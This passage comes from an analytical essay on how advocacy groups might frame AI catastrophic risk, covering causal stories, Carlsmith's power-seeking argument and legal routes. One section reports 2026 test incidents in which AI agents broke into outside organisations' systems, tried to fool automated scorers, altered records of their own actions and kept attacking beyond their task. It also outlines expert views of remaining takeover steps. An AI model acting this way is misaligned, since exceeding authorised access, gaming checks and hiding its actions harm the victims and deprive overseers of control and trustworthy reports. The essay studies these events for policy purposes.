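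Campaigners therefore probably gain less than they expect by saying "everyone could die" instead of "most people could die." The stronger claim also has a drawback, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to speak for the dead.

### Scoring the three kinds of AI harm

On the test question for this trait, only present harms score well.

| Kind of harm | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
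| Loss of control | No | No victims yet, and no distinct group at risk |
| Catastrophic misuse | No | No victims yet, though people can picture them |
| Present harms | Yes, for the best cases | Named people have died, some of them children |

**Loss of control** fits this trait least well. It threatens everyone, so no group is more obviously vulnerable than the rest, and in the worst case no one would survive to testify. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could call on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. The closest equivalent for loss of control is an engineer who has seen a model misbehave in a test and can supply evidence, but has not been injured.

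**Catastrophic misuse** also scores "no", but its victims are easier to imagine. An engineered virus would fill hospitals, and some patients would recover and describe it. Campaigners can already turn to survivors of pandemics or chemical attacks, who know what such an event is like even though AI had no part in theirs. The score would change immediately after a first attack.

Until then, nobody knows who the victims would be, and some research suggests that this matters in itself. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to donate toward a house for a needy family. Some were told that the charity had already chosen the family, and others that it would choose later. Neither group learned anything about the family, yet people gave more when it had already been chosen. The result belongs to the same body of research that has replicated poorly,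 so it deserves limited weight. The AI case is also harder, because some family was certain to get the house, whereas an AI-assisted attack may never happen.

**Present harms** score "yes" because of cases such as a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The victim is identifiable, the injury is bodily, and the public readily sees a child as vulnerable. Not everything critics of AI object to has these traits. A man whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match is an identifiable victim, but he usually has no physical injury. A worker who loses a job to software has no bodily injury either, and in many cases can't prove that software was the reason.

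### If everyone is a potential victim

Some advocates may reply that universal danger is an advantage. A landmine campaign has to persuade people in safe countries to care about strangers, while a campaign against loss of control can appeal to each listener's wish to stay alive. It also avoids the problem of victims who seem foreign. In the replication with 1,835 Americans, participants donated less to children described as Russian than to those described as American.

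Some theory also supports this reply. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) considers several possible causes of the effect, one of which is that people respond more to the share of a group that dies than to the number. Ten deaths are more alarming in a village of 200 than in a country of millions. A single named victim is one out of one, the highest share possible. Extinction would also kill 100% of the group, so on this account it should alarm people as much as anything could.

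The surveys by Coleman and colleagues partly support the reply. When Americans were asked about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Participants did not consider the danger remote, either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction within about a century was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Of the Americans who answered a question about prevention, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk.

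Support was lower when people ranked extinction against other problems. A different American sample ranked eight issues in March 2024, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Homelessness affects a small part of the population, but people can see who suffers from it. Rankings varied more for extinction than for any other issue, which suggests that some participants put it near the top while many put it near the bottom.

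Stressing the stakes did not change these priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half the participants how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The comparison lowered the median probability at which they would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But they gave extinction no higher priority relative to health care, education and other current issues than the control group did. In another experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities did not change, and they came to think extinction was less likely.

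One explanation is that when a danger is shared, each person has a reason to leave the work to others, since everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they helped. Amputees or bereaved parents have suffered something that most people have not, so they have a reason to find one another and organize. People who might all die in an AI catastrophe have no such experience to unite them beforehand.

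A threat to everyone is therefore more useful for putting AI on the public agenda than for persuading an established NGO to take up the issue. Politicians can draw on broad concern even if it is shallow, but a human rights organization looks for people whom someone has treated worse than others.

### Children and future generations as substitute victims

A campaigner can try to supply the missing victims by talking about children. This makes the danger easier to picture and names a group that almost everyone regards as vulnerable. It also suits extinction risk, because extinction would kill the listener's own children, even though nobody can say which city an engineered virus would reach first.

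A photograph of that daughter cannot document an injury, because she is healthy and has nothing to report to an NGO researcher. Viewers have to accept a forecast before the picture means anything, and those who doubt the forecast may feel manipulated. Present harms from chatbots, by contrast, have child victims who can describe what happened to them.

Future generations are a more ambitious substitute. Appealing to them has some force, since a brief reminder about humanity's long-term future doubled the share of people in both countries who found extinction uniquely bad. Participants in Coleman and colleagues' research also rated the duty to protect future generations among the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad. But neither study tested whether thinking about future people leads anyone to donate, join a campaign or vote differently.

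Future people are also unusual victims of extinction because they would never be born. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists can suffer a loss, and an NGO that defends the rights of actual people will find the idea hard to use. A catastrophe that left survivors would avoid this difficulty because their children would exist and would grow up with the damage.

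## A short causal chain to a clear culprit

Campaigners also have to explain how a harm happens and who is to blame. They can do both in one sentence for a landmine, but for loss of control they have to describe a long series of events that has not happened yet and in which nobody means to hurt anyone. The companies they would accuse are few and easy to name, but the leaders of some have themselves warned the public about the danger.

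### Stone's four causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people treat a hardship as a political problem only once they believe that humans cause it and could prevent it. Until then they regard it as bad luck. Stone called the explanations that advocates offer "causal stories" and sorted them by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

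| | Nobody intended the result | Someone intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody guided the action** | Accident: an earthquake or a storm | Mechanical cause: a machine, or a person drilled to act like one, carries out someone else's design |
| **Someone acted on purpose** | Inadvertence: a side effect that came from ignorance or carelessness | Intention: someone knowingly caused the harm |

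A landmine fits the mechanical category because nobody guides it when it explodes, but it does what its designers and the soldiers who buried it wanted. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public policy textbook, lists hurricanes and floods as accidents. Its examples of intention include companies that chose higher profits over controlling pollution.

Campaigners usually try to present a problem as less accidental and more intentional. One of Stone's examples is *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader attributed road deaths to carmakers' decisions to save money on safety. Until then, most people had blamed bad luck or bad drivers.

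This move changes what campaigners can demand. People send aid when a flood destroys a town, but if it flooded because a company knowingly let a dam decay, campaigners can insist that the company repair the dam, compensate the victims or face punishment. Stone adds that people who learn that their suffering has the same cause can join forces, and that whoever supplies the accepted explanation gains authority to fix the problem.

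Psychologists find that people tend to react with anger when they hold an individual responsible for an event and with sympathy when they see a structural cause, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*.

The accused instead argue that the harm was an accident or an unforeseeable side effect, and they can also say that the matter is complicated. Stone observed that explanations involving many institutions and a long history are of little use in politics because they offer no obvious place to intervene.

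Policy does not always follow the causal story, though. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces American newspaper coverage of measles after a vaccine became available. Journalists first treated the disease as an accident of nature. They then blamed people who did not understand vaccination and officials who cut programs, and finally people who deliberately spread misinformation. But while coverage increasingly blamed individuals, the federal government expanded its role in providing vaccines, and states gave local authorities more power to require them.

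Nobody intends the deaths in a loss-of-control catastrophe, so campaigners cannot honestly accuse AI companies of causing them intentionally. They can argue that the companies are reckless, which lies between inadvertence and intention, because the companies know their work might kill people and carry on regardless. This accusation depends heavily on what the companies know, so their own warnings become evidence.

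### Counting the links

For a landmine, the chain from act to injury has two links:

1. A soldier buries a mine.
2. A child steps on it, and it explodes.

The loss-of-control scenario described earlier, in which a company uses copies of a model to run its research, has eight:

1. A company builds a model that can do much of its research.
2. Training leaves the model with a goal the engineers did not intend.
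3. The company's tests do not reveal that goal.
4. The company puts thousands of copies to work.
5. The copies spread to computers outside the company.
6. They gain control of money and infrastructure.
7. People try to shut them down and fail.
8. A great many people die.

The exact number of links is somewhat arbitrary, because any chain can be divided more finely. A longer account of a landmine injury would include the factory, the arms dealer and the government that never cleared the field. It matters more that people have seen both landmine links thousands of times, so hardly anyone disputes them, while nobody has seen the whole AI chain occur.

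When the links in a causal chain are uncertain, each added link makes the whole chain less likely. Suppose a listener is 90% sure of each link, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The listener should then give a two-link chain an 81% chance of occurring in full, and an eight-link chain only a 43% chance.

Campaigners can shorten the story to one sentence that is easy to follow: "Companies are building machines smarter than people, and they don't know how to control them." Some advocates add a comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent.

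The short version works only until someone asks how the machines would kill people. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also considers the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, and that engineers can influence many aspects of the systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

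Catastrophic misuse has a shorter chain. A company releases a model, a group gets past its safeguards, the model helps the group make a virus, the group releases it, and people die. The public already knows that terrorists kill people and that viruses spread. Opponents will mostly dispute the middle of the chain, asking whether the group learned anything from the model that it could not have found in a library.

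### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to write out the causal chain for loss of control. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. He asked how likely AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His argument has six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and said why it might be false.

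| Premise | Probability | All premises so far | An opening for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialized tools may do the same work |
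| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures would come first, and people would respond |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | A very costly disaster is still far from total defeat |
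| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which comes to about 0.05, or 5%.

An opponent can weaken the argument by disputing just one of its numbers. Lowering the third from 40% to 20%, and accepting the rest, cuts the total to about 2.6%. Opponents can also attack different premises. An engineer may think that testing will catch the problem, while an economist may think that companies will avoid trillion-dollar mistakes out of self-interest. An AI risk campaigner has to answer both objections, which landmine campaigners don't face.

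Carlsmith's argument also ends in a permanent loss of human power, which is a poor fit for a human rights NGO. AI systems might kill people to take that power, but he notes that they could also gain it largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. A campaign about bodily harm would have to show how the loss of power leads to deaths.

Carlsmith treated his 5% estimate as uncertain. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also noted that people may hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the total, and that they may underestimate how much the truth of one premise should change their view of the next. Because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, he regarded the total as a lower bound. To check for such distortions, he rewrote the argument with three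 premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar material with a different set of claims. One of them, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, is not a separate premise in Carlsmith's list.

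A stronger objection, raised in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, is that Carlsmith's approach may bias readers toward low estimates. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to occur, but one could instead ask what has to go right before catastrophe becomes extremely unlikely. If safety required four things to go right, and each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of safety would be only 41%.

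Campaigners could use the doubtful links in this chain by asking a company to show that its tests would detect a dangerous goal, that its computers would keep the model from escaping, and that its staff could shut the model down. Any doubt would then count against the company. Regulators already put this burden of proof on the makers of new drugs, so the public is familiar with the idea. But campaigners would be asking for proof of safety instead of condemning an injury, because a company that lacks such proof has not yet hurt anyone.

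In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a November 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in the double digits. That statement is not limited to the period before 2070, so it does not show exactly how far his original estimate has moved.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, reviewed the six premises and gave them a lower combined probability of 1%. They were more confident than Carlsmith in the first three. For example, they gave the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build a 58% chance, compared with his 40%. But they put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 25%, compared with his 65%, and the chance that it would grow into a permanent loss of power at 5%, compared with his 40%.

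The superforecasters therefore mostly accepted that people would build dangerous systems, but doubted that the systems would defeat everyone's efforts to stop them. Campaigners also have the least evidence for those later links in the causal chain.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

Some of the earlier links in the chain have already occurred. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into other organizations' systems while companies were testing the agents.

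The largest case began in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. This led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

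The agents appear to have been trying to get a passing score. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also altered parts of the records of their own actions. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

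Anthropic then searched its records of about 141,000 test runs. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and in September it added a fourth incident. In all four, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's database.

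The victims of these incidents were organizations, which lost data, money or time. None of the incidents caused bodily harm, but they are relevant to most of the eight links.

| Link in the loss-of-control chain | What had happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. A model can do much of a company's research | Partly: Anthropic reported that Claude wrote most of the code added to its own software |
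| 2. Training leaves an unintended goal | Partly: agents tried to fool the scorer or pursued a task recklessly |
| 3. Tests do not reveal it | Yes: Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of problems this severe |
| 4. The company puts thousands of copies to work | Partly: OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but in tests |
| 5. Copies spread outside | Partly: agents broke into outside systems, but there were no known lasting copies |
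| 6. They gain money and infrastructure | Barely: one model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and failed |
| 7. People cannot shut them down | No: Hugging Face contained the attack |
| 8. People die | No |

People disagree about how far this advances the case for loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on METR's investigation, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She was impressed by the number of agents, their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to tamper with records.

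In Cotra's account, several steps remain. Agents would have to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, and weaken the company's security. The company would have to hand over more and more of its work to them. Finally, governments and armies would have to depend on AI so heavily that the agents could seize power by force. Cotra thought that agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within about six months. This estimate is useful, but it is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, and a skeptic could accept everything METR found and still think each remaining step unlikely.

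Skeptics also question the incidents themselves, because the companies had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the safeguards that ship with their products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting, and a Constellation analyst said it was unclear whether the models were escaping on their own.

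The investigations partly address this objection. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. When Anthropic reran its most serious case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Other results were more reassuring. A different Claude model ended its attack as soon as it realized that it was on the real internet, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. Anthropic found no sign that its models had worked together, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to avoid oversight. The models therefore went much further than anyone had authorized, but they were pursuing goals that people had given them rather than seeking power for its own sake.

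In Carlsmith's argument, such incidents can either strengthen or weaken the case for catastrophe. They make the early premises more believable, but he expected such "warning shots" and cited them as a reason to doubt that a trillion-dollar disaster would follow, because people might respond by recalling products, passing laws or signing agreements. The incidents lower the chance of catastrophe only if somebody acts on them, and Cotra fears that later agents will hide their actions too well to give another clear warning.

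For campaigners, the break-ins have a clear advantage over the full scenario because the story, "A company lost control of its AI agents during a test, and they attacked another company," is short and true and has a named culprit. But nobody in the story is injured. If a similar break-in shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, the same short causal chain would end in bodily harm.

### Who is to blame?

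At first sight, frontier AI has an unusually clear culprit. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, whereas billions of people contribute to climate change. The public knows many of these companies by name, and each has a headquarters, a chief executive and a record of public promises. They could also choose not to train a more powerful model next year, since no law requires them to.

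But each company can blame someone else, starting with its competitors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leading companies increasingly agree that development may have to slow, but none can slow down alone without losing ground. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies between countries. Many people in the industry believe an American pause would give China an advantage.

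This defense is more respectable than a claim of ignorance. It also replaces a guilty company with a structural cause, which should produce less anger, according to the research on blame. Carlsmith takes the defense seriously but does not think it settles the matter. He wrote that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is that someone else may build it anyway, but also that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

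Campaigners can answer the race defense as the landmine campaign did. Governments that kept landmines could also say that their enemies had them, and the campaign responded by demanding one rule for all governments. An AI campaign could do the same, accusing companies that lobby against common rules and governments that fail to adopt them. This would make the culprit clearer, but accusing a company of blocking a rule is less vivid than accusing someone of maiming a child.

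Users are another possible target. After an AI-assisted pandemic, most people would blame the attackers first, so campaigners would need the public to see the company as an arms dealer who sold to anyone. The company would reply that it had built safeguards and the attackers broke them. How well that defense worked would depend on whether the company had known the safeguards were weak.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an overview of ways AI could lead to disaster, lists the concentration of power among a few humans alongside misuse and loss of control. If a few people used AI to take power, they would be the culprits, and they would have intended the result. The possible culprits in a campaign about "AI risk" in general therefore include terrorists, careless engineers and would-be dictators, and listeners may not know whom to be angry with.

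Loss of control adds a difficulty for campaigners because the machine seems to make choices. People readily describe an AI agent as if it had decided to break in, and once they do, the company starts to look like a bystander or even another victim. Landmine campaigners never faced this problem, because nobody blames the mine itself.

The break-ins show how easily the explanation can shift. All four of Stone's stories fit the same events:

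- **Accident:** someone set up a test incorrectly, and a model reached the internet.
- **Mechanical cause:** the company trained the models to complete hacking tasks, and they did so.
- **Inadvertence:** the company failed to check that its test was sealed off.
- **Intention, or close to it:** the company knew that such models were dangerous and ran them without safeguards anyway.

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In its first report, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and it described their behavior as reckless.

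Anthropic called its models "reckless", a word campaigners would welcome but would apply to the company. Anthropic's description is probably an honest account of what its researchers found, and the company accepted that its training and testing had fallen short. Even so, readers who learn that "Claude was reckless" may give less thought to the people who decided to run it. To keep the blame on a culprit who can respond to pressure, campaigners have to describe what people did: who approved the test, who failed to check the connection, and who had warned them. California took this approach when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging inadequate safeguards.

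On the test questions for these two traits, the three kinds of AI harm score as follows.

| Kind of harm | Short causal chain | Clear culprit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | No | Partly | Experts dispute the later links, and the companies can blame the race |
| Catastrophic misuse | Partly | Partly | The attacker is plainly guilty, but campaigners want to regulate the company |
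| Present harms | Partly | Yes, for the best cases | One company runs the product, but it may deny that the product caused the injury |

Present harms only partly fit the pattern of a short causal chain, because many of them depend on a person's state of mind. In the chatbot case, the company can argue that the teenager was already ill, and the parents cannot show what would have happened without the conversations. With a landmine, there is no such doubt about what caused the injury. Still, only one link in the chatbot case is disputed, and a jury can weigh the evidence for it.

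### When the accused issue the warnings

Companies accused of endangering the public usually deny it, but leading AI companies have responded differently. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

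In late July, a week or two after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their main concern was AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

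Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. In its September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic again supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing.

The signatories of the July statement did not ask any company to slow down, so they asked for less than the headlines suggested. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them "don't want a pause" and want only the option of one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, TheZvi approved of the statement and explained how its wording had attracted so many people. It used the word "pacing", which sounds milder than a pause or shutdown, and it separated preparing to act from acting. It also left out the full extent of the threat, so people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get.

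These choices helped the statement's organizers but make the statement less useful to an accuser. In Stone's terms, its explanation is structural, because it attributes the problem to the world's lack of certain tools rather than to any company. It also presents AI companies' employees as able to help fix the problem. Stone noted that those who supply the accepted explanation gain authority over the remedy, and an NGO that wants to restrain the companies may not want them to have it.

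There is still a strong case that admissions help campaigners. They rebut the objection that the danger is a fantasy of outsiders, which the campaign against autonomous weapons faced. A company that has publicly warned of catastrophe also cannot later say that nobody could have foreseen one, which makes its conduct look less inadvertent and more reckless.

Tobacco is the obvious comparison, but an imperfect one, because AI companies have put many of their worries in press releases, while cigarette companies knew that their product killed people and hid it. When the cigarette companies' internal documents came out, the concealment caused much of the outrage. A campaigner can easily prove that an AI company knew about a risk, but will find it harder to create a scandal about something the company announced itself.

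Suspicion that the warnings are marketing makes this harder still. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. After Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, Chirag Mehta of Constellation Research mocked the announcement as a boast that the company had beaten OpenAI by hacking three organizations. This is evidence that some informed observers hear such disclosures as advertising, but we can't infer what the wider public thinks from a few analysts' jokes.

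The marketing explanation fits some statements better than others. A general warning about superintelligence does a company little harm and may impress investors. Calling for rules that bind every company at once also does it little harm, because it loses nothing relative to its rivals and can carry on as before until the rules take effect. Large companies may even gain if smaller ones struggle to comply.

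Reports of specific failures hurt a company more because they invite lawsuits and worry customers. TechSpot reported that Anthropic admitted the incidents reflected a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned". Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million records and said its first explanation had been too confident. These disclosures are unlikely to have been advertising. The company did have another reason to make them, since OpenAI's incident had already led people to ask whether other companies had similar problems.

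Individuals can also make their warnings harder to dismiss as salesmanship by giving up a well-paid job. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over fears that AI could escape human control, which caused what Digital Journal's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) called a "furore".

A more serious problem for campaigners is that the companies hold most of the evidence against themselves. OpenAI allowed METR's investigators into its offices and shared more than a thousand records of agents' behavior, and METR praised its openness. But OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators said the removals had not affected their main conclusions, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their decisions about the text. Forlini (2026),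 in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the attack.

An NGO that relies on voluntary disclosures learns most about the most open companies, and risks punishing them for their openness. Anthropic's critics know about its four break-ins because the company looked for them. A company that never searched its records would appear to have a cleaner history. Campaigners could avoid this problem by criticizing companies for failing to investigate or report, as well as for the failures they admit.

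NGOs can also hold companies to their public statements. If a chief executive says the world needs a way to slow AI down, an NGO can ask the company to support a particular law, with dates and penalties, and publish the answer. A company that agrees becomes an ally on that law, while one that refuses or lobbies against it can no longer blame its rivals for the lack of a common rule.

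## An existing legal frame

Campaigners against frontier AI risk can invoke several older rules and a few new state laws, but none clearly forbids a company from building a system it may be unable to control. AI companies' warnings about their own products may matter in court, where liability often depends on what a company knew. But courts mostly deal with injuries that have already happened.

### What a law gives a campaign

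When the conduct that campaigners oppose already breaks a rule, they do not have to argue for a new norm, and they can take their complaint to a body such as a court, a UN committee or a regulator.

The rule also determines what researchers need to document. Under the UN Convention against Torture, for example, they have to establish that the victim suffered severe pain, that someone inflicted it for a purpose such as extracting a confession, and that an official was involved. Finally, the law usually provides a remedy, such as compensation or an order to stop the violation.

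Much of this works badly for a catastrophe that has not happened. A plaintiff who sues for damages normally has to prove that the defendant caused an injury, which nobody can do before the injury occurs. After a catastrophe, the loss could be more than any company could pay, and there might be no court left to order payment. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

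Law can also address danger before anyone is hurt. Drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home without hitting anybody. But a legislature had to outlaw it first, and campaigners want to know whether any existing rule treats frontier AI development similarly.

### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, wrote in 2018 that governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. It added that a government can violate this duty even if nobody dies. This makes the right to life more useful than most law against a future risk.

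The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Experts warned the authorities in 1991 that methane might explode at a rubbish dump next to a slum in Istanbul. The authorities did not act in time, and an explosion killed 39 people in 1993. The court held that governments must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision. By the same reasoning, a government would have to license frontier developers, inspect their tests and intervene when a company could not contain its models.

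But the Istanbul case reached the court because people had died and a survivor sued. The experts in that case had also described a well-understood hazard at a particular site, whereas experts disagree about how likely loss of control of AI is. A government could reply that it only has to take reasonable measures, and that halting a major industry over a disputed forecast would be disproportionate. Courts in several countries have rejected similar arguments about climate change, although warming had already begun by then.

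The covenant is also hard to enforce against the countries where companies build frontier AI. It binds governments, so an NGO can't use it to sue a company directly. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its courts could not enforce it without further legislation, and has never let individuals complain to the committee. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. An NGO can still submit evidence when the committee reviews the United States, and quote any criticism that results.

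### Koh and Walton on international law

Governments also owe duties to one another. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters killed more than forty British sailors. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between countries, never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, contends that governments arguably owe similar care when they let companies develop AI agents on their territory.

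Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. If governments owe a duty of care, the warnings strengthen the case that they have breached it, because such a duty depends on what a government knew or should have known.

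Lawyers can clarify existing rules without waiting for a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other specialists formed the Oxford Process, which published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, including those that affect health care and elections. More than 100 experts signed each statement, and the group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Another Just Security article defends this approach on the grounds that the International Court of Justice has applied the laws of war to all weapons, whatever their technology.

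In one of the 2026 break-ins, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, according to the nonprofits' complaint. Australia could argue that the United States had failed to supervise a dangerous activity. But an NGO cannot bring that claim for Australia, governments seldom sue their allies, and the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

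Not all scholars share Koh and Walton's confidence in international law. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) accepts that international governance of AI may be desirable but treats the use of international law as an open question. Koh and Walton call for new efforts to regulate AI, so their argument better supports a campaign for new rules than an accusation that someone has broken an existing one.

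### Corporate human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies directly. Under them, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how its business might harm people's rights, preventing or reducing the harm, checking whether its measures worked, and reporting on them.

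Due diligence covers potential harms as well as actual ones. A company that cannot address them all at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. Human extinction would rank highest on all three. A company that may cause a harm should also take the steps necessary to prevent it, which for some frontier models could mean not building them.

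Tech Policy Press' *AI and the dangerous fiction of all lawful use* argues that companies keep this responsibility when governments fail to protect people, and that AI companies should build due diligence into product design. On this view, the lack of a law requiring care would not excuse a careless frontier developer.

Human rights NGOs already know how to use this standard. In 2022, Amnesty International used it to argue that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. An Amnesty researcher could apply the same standard to a frontier developer, although the Myanmar report documented violence that had already happened.

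The main weakness is enforcement, because the UN principles are not binding. NGOs can complain to government offices that promote similar OECD guidelines, but those offices can only mediate and publish their conclusions. The European Union passed a law in 2024 that would require due diligence from very large companies, then narrowed and delayed it. Frontier developers also publish long risk assessments already, so an NGO would have to show that a company's assessment was inadequate, which takes technical expertise.

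### The precautionary principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This precautionary principle suits loss of control over AI because it applies even when experts disagree about the later steps in the causal chain. A strict version would require developers to prove that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

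But the Rio text concerns environmental damage, and campaigners could extend it to AI only by analogy. Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle is binding. The European Union has written it into its treaties, while the United States has long resisted treating it as a general rule of international law. In a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to settle the question.

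The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that precaution can justify either delaying a technology or proceeding with it, because delay carries risks too. An AI company could say that a pause would let patients die waiting for medicines that AI might discover. Campaigners can answer that those medicines could still arrive later, whereas extinction would be irreversible. This is a good answer for people who think extinction is a real possibility, but it will not persuade those who dismiss it.

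Campaigners have asked for new limits instead of relying on this principle. The appeal *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) called on governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026.

### Product liability and public nuisance

State law in the United States offers a more practical route, because it applies directly to companies and courts can enforce it. Under product liability law, a company that sells a defective product must compensate people the product injures, often even if it was careful. This gives AI developers a reason to choose safer designs and warn users. Families have used product liability law in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

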